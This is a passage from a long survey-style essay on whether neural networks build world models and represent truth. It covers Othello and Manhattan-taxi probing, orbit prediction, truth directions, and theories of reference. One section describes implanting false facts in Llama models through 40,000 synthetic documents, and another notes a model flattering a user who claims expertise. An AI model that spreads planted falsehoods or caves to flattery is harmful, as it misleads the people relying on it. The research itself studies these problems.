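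Even if a network uses an internal representation of the Othello board, that representation might be right in ordinary games and wrong in unusual ones. Researchers therefore also have to test whether the system still behaves as the true structure requires in conditions unlike its training. A study can show that a network contains or uses some information without showing that it behaves correctly in such conditions. Much of the later dispute about Othello concerns what the network does with its board representation in tasks other than choosing a legal move.

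According to Beckmann and Queloz, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, explained why the simplest probes had initially failed. They probed for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black and white. The simplest kind of probe then read the board almost perfectly. A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's turn. To read off its colour, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, which the simplest probes cannot do because they only compute a weighted sum.

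So the result of a probe depends on the categories the researchers choose. The successful categories resemble "here" and "there", since a disc's label changes with the player's turn even if the disc stays the same. But the result doesn't show that the network relates the two labels as two players' views of one disc. Its task may require only the label for the player who is about to move.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with several newer language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). According to Beckmann and Queloz, these models developed very similar internal boards. Beckmann and Queloz also report that the patterns for neighbouring squares lie close together, forming a rough picture of the board. They did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues had found a grid, though a more jumbled one, even in a network with random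 weights.

Other researchers doubt that the network has a single coherent model of the game. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that describes the network's calculations as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of local rules of thumb. The network also seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when few squares are left and a shortcut may be enough.

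Vafa and colleagues tested how networks trained on Othello games learn a new task based on the board. They randomly labelled a small number of games 0 or 1, giving games that led to the same board the same label. They then trained the networks further on these examples and checked how the networks labelled other games. A network that represented each game by its board should label games with the same board alike and be able to distinguish those with different boards. The networks did neither reliably, and they were especially likely to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. In another test, the researchers trained networks to output the whole board. The boards the networks produced often contained mistakes but still implied the correct legal moves.

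This fits the training, which rewarded the networks only for predicting moves. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues' claim that the network uses an internal board to predict moves, but it suggests that the board is less readily available for other purposes than it would be to a person who could see it. Someone looking at an Othello board who is asked for the first time whether black has more discs on the edge can count them.

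### Routes through Manhattan

A high rate of legal moves can be easy to achieve. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with a thousand rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without regard to the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

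A better test looks at longer continuations. If two routes through a city end at the same corner, the same onward routes should be possible after both. If they end at different corners, some onward route should be possible after one but not the other. Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to networks they had trained on taxi directions for Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-west. One network learned from the shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that mimicked the effects of traffic, and a third from random walks.

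The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one. They always left a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by a probe | Same onward routes after reaching the same place (1 is perfect) | Valid routes without detours | With a random detour at 10% of turns | With a random detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
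| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. Yet a detour at only one turn in a hundred was enough to reduce its valid routes from 99% to 69%. Its training had contained only efficient routes, so it had seldom had to recover from a bad turn. The network trained on random walks had seen far more varied routes and coped much better. It also passed the test with different corners almost perfectly, which the other two failed. (Othello networks showed the same contrast. One trained on random games stayed nearly perfect when the researchers forced unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once.)

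Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw a street map that fit the directions from the random-walk network. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they took correct directions and changed turns at random as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from these was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that occasional mistakes in using a good map could not explain the network's directions.

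Language models showed a similar mismatch on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed where three people sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set but not after the other.

### What the taxi network contains

The conclusion about the map was reasonable given the outputs, but it now looks wrong for the network trained on random walks. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that network's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. They also altered the activity to place the taxi next to its destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network responded at least once with the turn that would complete the journey from there.

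A map has to connect intersections as well as list them. To test for these connections, the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection, supplied a turn, and recorded which other pattern grew most. The pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. A separate part of the network's activity encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers disabled this part, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

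The impossible streets came mainly from errors about where the taxi was. The network stores patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in a small space where they overlap, so activating one partly activates others. If a ride has been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the true location weakens, and the pattern for a wrong one can take over. The network may then make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training rides but 5.4% of the rides that tested the map. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the interfering activity, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90% in the four main kinds of failure. The control map may have come out so much better because errors of location would not look like randomly altered turns.

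They also looked again at 146 pairs of routes that end at the same place. In every pair, the activity showed the correct intersection after both routes, although 94 of the pairs had failed the test of onward routes. Those failures arose later, during difficult continuations.

The system has much of the relevant competence but failed in performance, like the adult who loses track of a cup in a conjuring trick. The explanation predicted which repairs would restore legal turns, and they largely did, so it was not just made up afterwards. For anyone who wants directions, though, an illegal turn is just as bad whichever part of the network caused it. The researchers' description of the map as "highly faithful" is also perhaps generous, since another intersection came first for nearly a quarter of the streets. Moreover, the detailed analysis concerns the network that had done best on Vafa and colleagues'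 tests. A network trained only on shortest routes, which broke down after a few detours, may not have an equally good map.

Better maps may not require larger networks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports experiments on the same taxi rides, using a network about as large as Vafa and colleagues' smaller one but with four times as many layers, each half as wide. Adding layers improved performance substantially, while widening them made little difference. The evaluation also left out journeys that needed longer planning than those in training, so that inconsistencies would be more likely to reflect a faulty map, which seems wise given Beckmann and colleagues' findings.

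### Planets without gravitation

Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. One can predict a planet's position from either account, but only Newton's gives the force. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's account.

A model trained on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. Researchers then trained it further to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The correct law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),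 which does not include the distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from the same examples, so the examples were sufficient in number and quality.

Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the task to three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times, with a number for ten of them, and had to supply the remaining numbers. The numbers were the strengths of the force, but the models were not told this. Most of the results were poor. Text about Newton's law is plentiful, so the models probably failed to recognise that it applied here. The models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

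*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the original failure to the way the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The network had to learn from the data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that the network represented the positions on a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud instead of a circle, which makes it hard to learn a law about distances.

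Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training to make the predictions more stable. What the networks learned then depended on how many past positions they could use. With a long record, they fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve. With only the most recent positions, they came to represent forces. Newton's laws make this possible because, over a short time step Δ*t*,

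next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet now is in relation to the sun.

So networks of this general kind can arrive at Newton's account, although Liu and colleagues had to restrict them in a way that favoured it. Their two kinds of network are another example of good predictions from different internal models, and here the models differ in what they represent as well as in how they calculate. But a network that fits an ellipse still captures the facts about where planets go. Astronomers before Newton didn't know the law of gravitation, yet they thought of Mars as a particular thing and of its position as a fact they could be wrong about. Failing to recover the law is therefore evidence of a limited grasp of physics, but hardly evidence about whether a system thinks in terms of facts.

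### Squares, discs and particular things

Beckmann and Queloz use findings of this kind to argue that language models can have understanding, which they take to be a grasp of connections. They distinguish having concepts, representing the state of the world, and grasping principles. Their main example of a concept is a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When researchers at Anthropic, which made the model, raised this activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the pattern affected what the model wrote and didn't just accompany mentions of the bridge. Their example of a principle is the general method for sums on the 113-hour clock.

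Representing the state of the world comes closest to thinking about facts. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish static from dynamic representations. In a static representation, connections learned in training link, for example, the pattern for the bridge to a pattern for being in San Francisco. In a dynamic one, the model updates its representation as the situation changes, as the Othello network does after every move. Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about how far this extends, because a board game is a closed world with perfect information, and a model may switch to a shortcut whenever one is available.

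A link between two patterns is less than Glauer and Hildebrandt require. If the training text had consistently placed the bridge in Los Angeles, the same process would have linked it to Los Angeles. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that such a link would be mistaken. They discuss a theory of representation on which training gives an internal pattern the function of standing for something, so it is an error when the pattern becomes active for something else. By this standard, the taxi network misrepresents its location when the pattern for the wrong intersection becomes active. It often recovers using its record of earlier positions. But Mira could say that the apple had not been green a moment ago either, whereas the taxi network can recover without treating its earlier location as having been wrong.

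Othello is also a poor test of whether a network represents particular objects. The discs never move, and the legal next moves depend only on whose turn it is and whether each of the 64 squares holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. A system that registered only features at places, like the Strawsonian infant, could represent the whole board without treating any disc as one thing that lasts through time. The Othello network may therefore have an excellent model of its world and still lack the ontology of objects that human adults have. The taxi network is no better a test, since its world contains only a fixed set of places and a single taxi.

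Chess would be a slightly better test. A player may castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved, so two boards can look identical and still allow different moves because of one rook's past. A network that learned from lists of chess moves would have to take this into account. But it could do so with a stored value that changes when a rook leaves its corner, as ordinary chess programs do. A more informative game would have many identical pieces, each with powers that depended on what had happened to it. Researchers could then look inside the network for a record that followed one piece from square to square. If they moved that record to an identical piece, and the network then predicted moves as if the powers had moved too, they would have good evidence that it used something like the mental files that psychologists attribute to infants.

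## Whether language models represent truth apart from plausibility

A network that tracks an Othello board records the facts of one small world, but a language model deals with statements about almost anything. Most of the true ones are also the ones people tend to write. If a model thinks in terms of facts, something in it should distinguish what is true from what is merely conceivable, likely or often said. Many researchers have looked for a "truth direction" in a network's internal activity that would make this distinction.

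### A direction in two dimensions

The activity at one layer of a network is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The list defines a point in a space with that many dimensions. To look for a truth direction, researchers run the network on statements they know to be true or false and record the point for each, usually at the full stop, where the network has processed the whole sentence. They then look for a direction that separates the true statements from the false ones. The simplest method is to average the points for the true statements, average the points for the false ones, and take the direction from the false average to the true average.

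Suppose a network represented each sentence with only two numbers. The first is 3 if the city and country in the sentence usually go together and −3 if they don't. The second is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The sentence's score is the sum of these numbers after each is multiplied by the matching number in the arrow, and a positive score counts as "true".

| Sentence | True? | Point | Score with arrow (6, 2) | Score with arrow (0, 2) |
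|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (3, 1) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−3, −1) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (3, −1) | 16 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (−3, 1) | −16 | 2 |

The arrow (6, 2) comes from the first two sentences alone. It sorts those two correctly but gets both negated sentences wrong, because it consists mostly of the association between city and country. Averaging over all four sentences cancels that association and leaves (0, 2), which sorts all four correctly.

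Researchers can also push the activity along the arrow and see whether the network's answer changes. Suppose this network answers "true" whenever the second number is positive. Adding (0, 2) to the point for "Paris is in Japan" moves it to (−3, 1) and changes the answer from "false" to "true". Adding (6, 2) moves it to (3, 1) and also changes the answer. A successful push shows that the arrow includes something the network uses, but the arrow may include other things, such as the 6 here.

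### Truth, or something that goes with it

An early probe had similar trouble with negation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small classifiers to tell true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe their earlier tests of these classifiers. The original statements contained no negations. When the two researchers added some to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the classifiers had trained on other negated sentences. They concluded that a probe may track a property that only correlates with truth in its training examples. Negated sentences reveal one such property, but others are harder to remove, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

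Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to answer the objection by testing three sizes of Llama 2 on simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, including negated or opposite versions of many of them. In the two larger models, a direction in the model's activations fitted to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false with over 95% accuracy. Features specific to numbers can't easily explain this result.

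Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the direction only separated likely from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, so the most likely sentence was false. They fitted another direction to text that stated no facts but had likely or unlikely endings. On some sets of statements where probability did not match truth, this direction did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones. The models therefore represented something relevant to truth beyond the likelihood of the text.

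Pushing gave less clear results. Marks and Tegmark measured its effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the middle-sized model, the direction fitted to cities and their negations scored 0.85 when they pushed false statements about Spanish words towards true, and 0.97 when they pushed true statements towards false. But the direction fitted to likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, although it was a poor guide to truth elsewhere. Truth and probability correlated at 0.95 in these test sentences, so pushing towards either may have had much the same effect, as with the two arrows in the toy case.

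Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that their statements were too simple and uncontroversial to separate truth from being commonly believed.

### Other wordings and harder questions

Later work shows that the result depends on which layer of the network is examined. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted directions at every layer of four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a direction fitted to plain statements about cities separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer. But in layers 4 to 10 it classified the negated versions almost entirely backwards. By the middle layers, the same procedure gave a direction that worked for both. The network seems to associate Paris with France first and take "not" into account later.

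Training also affects whether a direction fitted to simple statements works on negated ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that in two models that had only had pre-training, the average true negated sentence lay below the average false one along such a direction, by 1.28 standard deviations in OLMo 2 and 1.43 in Apertus. After further training on example answers, it lay 0.69 above in OLMo 2 and 3.05 above in Apertus. The study did not check whether the models' individual answers followed the direction. These findings support a suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe.

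Poulis and colleagues also used claims that the model had to work out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five, or "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Directions for these claims appeared only in later layers. Directions fitted to simple facts worked much less well on claims that required the model to compute and store intermediate results. A person who has done the sum and looked up the cities can consider both claims true in the same sense. The models may have no single representation of this shared sense of truth, or the researchers' simple probes may have missed it.

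Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the wording more drastically. They added typing errors to sentences, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the style of the film character Yoda. They fitted a new probe to each altered set, so that a failure would reflect the model's activity rather than an old probe's narrow training. In all four model families, true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happened even with questions the model had answered correctly.

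We would expect this result if models recognise familiar assertions, but also if they represent truth and have trouble parsing the altered sentences. Someone who knows where Paris is may not recognise a claim about its location if the sentence has enough typing errors. An experimenter could test for this by asking the model to restate each altered sentence in plain words. If the model succeeded but its activity still didn't separate the true sentences from the false ones, misreading would not explain the result.

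### Fiction and pretence

Fiction makes it harder to say what a truth direction should do. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) fitted directions in Llama 3.3 70B to five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical claims, ethical claims and claims about stories. A direction fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four. So the same direction puts both "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" on the true side.

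Frodo does not exist, so it is not a fact that he carries the Ring. A detector of undisputed assertions would treat the sentence about him like a true sentence about the real world. But adults also call the Frodo sentence true, with "in the story" understood, so the result could reflect either truth or undisputed assertion. When Ying and colleagues removed the directions shared by all the kinds of sentence, they found others that worked for one kind and did little better than guessing on the rest. The model therefore has some activity specific to truth in fiction, though this activity separates true from false claims within stories and does not separate fiction from reality.

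Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then presented true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods. A direction that represents truth should therefore classify these cases backwards, while one that represents doing what the user expects should classify them correctly. The directions fitted to the five kinds did neither, scoring about 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. They also failed to detect when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

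A direction fitted to all the cases worked on each of them, so some general signal exists. But pushing a smaller Llama model along this general direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, while most of the narrower directions made it slightly better. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may only be a combination of narrower ones that the model uses. However, they tested the directions on factual questions after fitting the general one partly to cases of flattery, so the comparison may have been biased against the general direction.

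*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports an even starker change. The researchers fitted a "factuality" direction before any conversation had started, then told the model that it was opposite day. After a few examples of opposite answers, the false answers lay on the "factual" side and the true ones on the other. (The paper uses the quotation marks because it later fits more robust directions.) Yet a model can't reliably give the opposite of the right answer to a new question unless it has information about the right answer. This direction probably tracked what was appropriate to say in the conversation, and the information about what was true must have been elsewhere in the model.

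Sentences about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," are neither true nor false in the ordinary way. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes that can only answer "true" or "false" often classify such sentences confidently. These probes have to choose one answer, but they could do so with low confidence.

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) examined how sentences about fictional or invented things affect a model's other judgements. They gave 21 models a hundred such sentences, then asked whether a true sentence, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", was true, false or neither. After the invented sentences, models often no longer accepted more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Sentences about well-known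 fiction generally had a smaller effect.

This seems to count against the idea that the models treat Surat's location as independent of what anyone says. But a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk give a reader some reason to think that the question is part of a game. In the KaBLE tests, a reminder of what the question was about removed many of the errors, so it would be useful to add a reminder here that the question concerns the real world.

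### The impossible and the unlikely

Some things that did not happen could have happened, while others could not. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested whether the probabilities that models assign to sentences reflect this difference. They used 1,215 pairs of sentences and five models, dating from 2018 to 2023, that had only been pre-trained. The models almost always gave sentences about possible events a higher probability than sentences about impossible ones, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" over "The laptop bought the teacher". They distinguished likely events from unlikely ones less consistently, though still better than chance, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

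The models seem to separate impossible events from possible ones better than unlikely events from likely ones. This gap may reflect how well nouns fit with verbs, rather than a grasp of what could and couldn't happen. A laptop is the wrong kind of thing to buy anything, and a model can learn from text which kinds of noun go with which verbs. When both nouns refer to people, such as a nanny and a boy, the model needs more specific information about them. Kauf and colleagues found a related weakness in the models' scores, which carried over well from active to passive sentences but less well to sentences with the same meaning in different words ("The instructor purchased the computer").

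Neither pair contrasts a fact with something that is not a fact. The boy may well have tutored the nanny in chess last Tuesday. If he did, that is a fact, however unlikely, and a model that thinks in terms of facts should accept it on good evidence. The probability of a sentence also depends on what people bother to report, which Kauf and colleagues note is a poor guide to how often things happen.

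### Facts implanted by training

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models to accept falsehoods and then measured how firmly the models accepted them. For each of 24 false claims, they generated 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F. Others concerned plausible recent events, and the least plausible included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance. For comparison, they also tried asserting the claims in a prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

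The trained models relied on the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. When asked to write code for a smart oven, for instance, a model would use the false temperature. The claims also affected rough estimates of quantities only indirectly related to them, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted models did this too, though neither kind did so reliably with the most implausible claims. Editing the weights usually failed to produce this effect.

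When challenged, trained models mostly held on to their claims, except for the wildest, while prompted models often gave them up. The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Letting a different model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer made little difference. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

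Slocum and colleagues then applied a truth direction fitted to general knowledge. In both the trained and the prompted models, it classified most of the false claims as true and the corresponding correct claims as false. Yet the prompted models abandoned these claims when challenged. The direction could therefore classify a claim as true even if the model would not stand by it.

A stricter test looked for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted twenty true and twenty false claims in a smaller Llama model and added twenty that they had not implanted. They tested each claim with a direction fitted to the other fifty-nine. This method detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the model's original training data ended, and only two of five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable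 difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim, because the artificial documents had peculiarities, such as more words expressing surprise.

Holding on to a claim is also an imperfect sign of belief, since a person may believe something and then give it up after hearing a good argument. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat facts in its prompt as true. The model held on to them more firmly than with prompting alone, but still gave them up under repeated push-back. This may be sensible when the model has read something only once, in a prompt.

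A more telling result is that the same number of documents worked for the cake but not fully for gravity. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but flagged it as false when asked to find errors in a text. The false law conflicts with a lot of physics that the model had learned earlier. This could be a sign that the model's beliefs have to fit together, as Davidson thought anyone's must, but it could also be that older assertions of the correct law outnumbered the 40,000 new documents. Even the model that preferred 450°F to the common advice could base that preference only on other documents.

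### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal representation is like a belief. They argue that a system trained to predict words may still track truth. Evolution selected people for reproduction rather than for true beliefs, yet people track the truth in some areas because it is useful. Tracking truth may likewise help a model predict text.

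Their first standard is accuracy on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, since true beliefs should help to explain its success. Their second is coherence. A representation that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark the negation as false, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, because they describe the same arrangement. The third is uniformity, which requires the representation to work the same way across subjects. Fourth, the model must use the representation. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" towards falsity, a model choosing what to take out in the rain might pick a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

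All four conditions come in degrees, and different parts of a model's activity may satisfy different conditions. The model may not use Ying and colleagues' general direction, which is uniform, but it does use their narrower directions, which are not. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a convenience for researchers, and accept that a model might track truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense. That seems right, since we don't assume that a person's beliefs about apples and about arithmetic are stored in the same way. Coherence matters more than uniformity to thinking in terms of facts. A model that treats the two sentences about the cup and the dog alike does something close to what Mira and Jonas do when one says "here" and the other says "there" of the same apple.

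The standards do not fully answer Levinstein and Herrmann's objection to earlier probes. A representation of what most Westerners believe would be accurate on any set of uncontroversial statements. Herrmann and Levinstein say that it could also pass tests of coherence. It would also be very useful to a system that predicts what people write.

### A log of a system's thoughts

A truth direction would at best show which claims a model accepts. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to know much more. Activity for "apple" and "green" could be part of the thought that the apple is green or the thought that it isn't. The system might be judging that the apple is green, merely supposing it, or trying to make it green. Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would list the first one's attitudes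 over time. For a chess program, the log might list a goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

Glauer and Hildebrandt require a contrast between considering a state of affairs and taking it to be actual. Such a log would record that contrast if it showed a system supposing that an apple was green, looking, and then judging that it was not.

Current methods fall well short of this. Chalmers says that what an internal state represents may depend on what it carries information about and on how the system uses it. Probes rely mainly on the information. To train one, researchers must already know which claims are true, and a probe for one claim reveals nothing about other claims or about goals. Chalmers describes a partial improvement by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024). They used separate probes to detect names and countries in a model's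 activity, and another to match each name with its country. This yielded claims such as that Greg lives in Italy, rather than only showing that Greg and Italy had both come up.

Even a complete log might not decide the matter, because Chalmers allows "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. He does so to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. In this broad sense, even a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Glauer and Hildebrandt would call this reference de re. A log entry such as "judges that the apple is green" could also be the interpreter's way of describing a system that does not divide the world into apples and their properties. Chalmers allows for this to some extent, since he wants logs to include map-like contents and thoughts that our language cannot express.

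### What is so and what people say

To tell whether a direction represents truth or assertion, researchers need cases where a true statement is not asserted or a false one is. Suppose that in a story, Mira opens a drawer and finds a purple apple. Five neighbours, who have not looked, all say that the apple is green, which is more plausible but false in the story. No character says that it is purple. A direction fitted to ordinary statements should give "the apple is purple" the higher score if it represents truth, and "the apple is green" the higher score if it tracks plausibility or the number of people who say something.

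Researchers could then push the activity for "the apple is purple" towards falsity and ask the model what Jonas will see if he opens the drawer and what the neighbours said. If the direction represents what is so, the first answer should change and the second should stay the same. If the answer about the neighbours also changed, that would suggest the direction records what people have asserted. The experiment would test whether the network follows the truth rule or a detection rule that responds to what people usually accept.

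One could object that the narrator says the apple is purple, so a model might pass by trusting narrators over characters. The writer can reduce this problem by never stating the apple's colour directly. The narrator might instead say early on that all the fruit on a certain tree was purple, and much later that the apple came from that tree.

Arithmetic already provides cases of this kind. Probably nobody had written "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" before Poulis and colleagues used it, so a model can hardly recognise it as something people say. Yet Poulis and colleagues could tell from the activity of later layers whether such equations were correct. At least in arithmetic, models represent correctness apart from what anyone has asserted. The directions fitted to simple facts didn't carry over well to claims that needed several steps, so the arithmetic result does not show that models do the same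 for claims about cities or cakes.

For facts about the world, common misconceptions are a weaker test than they seem, because a model that rejects a popular myth may be repeating the experts who debunked it. A robot would allow a cleaner test. Its makers could train it on thousands of documents that describe the apple in a certain drawer as green, then let it open the drawer and see a purple one. If a direction fitted to ordinary sentences then marked both "the apple is purple" and "the documents say it is green" as true, it would be tracking something other than what people had written.

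## Whether the history of a system's words makes them refer

A language model learns nearly everything it can say about the world from what people have written. On some theories of language, its words can still refer to things in the world, because what a word refers to depends partly on where the speaker got it. If such a theory is right, two systems with the same answers and the same inner workings could differ in whether their words refer to anything.

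### Twin Earth and chains of use

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, people on both used the word "water" in the same situations and had the same beliefs about the liquid. Yet "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had been using the word for. Semantic externalism is the view that what words refer to depends partly on their causal and social history, and not only on what is in the speaker's head.

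Putnam also considered people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. According to Putnam, this is because she leaves it to experts to determine which trees the word applies to.

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman and tell their friends, who tell other people, and the name passes along a chain. Someone who hears it in a marketplace can refer to Feynman even if he couldn't tell him from another famous physicist. Kripke added that whoever learns the name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker he heard it from. If he gives the name "Napoleon" to his pet aardvark, he is not referring to the emperor.

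*Do Language Models' Words Refer* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) illustrates how little a speaker needs to know to refer to someone. Luke has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he reads a one-sentence article, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this, so Luke's only real information about Peano fits Gödel instead. But if Luke repeats the sentence in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone.

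### The octopus and the coconut

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn what words mean from their form alone. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words as they do. If the octopus had to pick out a coconut, knowing which words appear with "coconut" would not help, because it knows those words only by which other words they appear with.

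The octopus certainly lacks something that people who have seen coconuts possess. But what it lacks is the ability to recognise a coconut, and Putnam's speaker can't recognise a beech either. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots*, concludes from the case for externalism that the octopus is not an adequate test of reference. (He also notes that Bender and Koller did not distinguish meaning from reference, so it is unclear how much they wanted to deny.)

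Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that reference determines meaning. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, although no such machine is possible. The meaning of "postage stamp" does not come from the stamps people have seen. A piece of clear glass, or a scent used by intelligent ants, would be a stamp if someone paid for it and attached it to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning is its role, or how it connects with other concepts such as payment and delivery. Similarly, most people who learn that force equals mass times acceleration could not say what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them.

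Text can provide evidence of these roles because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare inferring the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They cite a study in which a model trained on text alone recovered much of the structure of human colour space, such as which colours are close to each other. They conclude that the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

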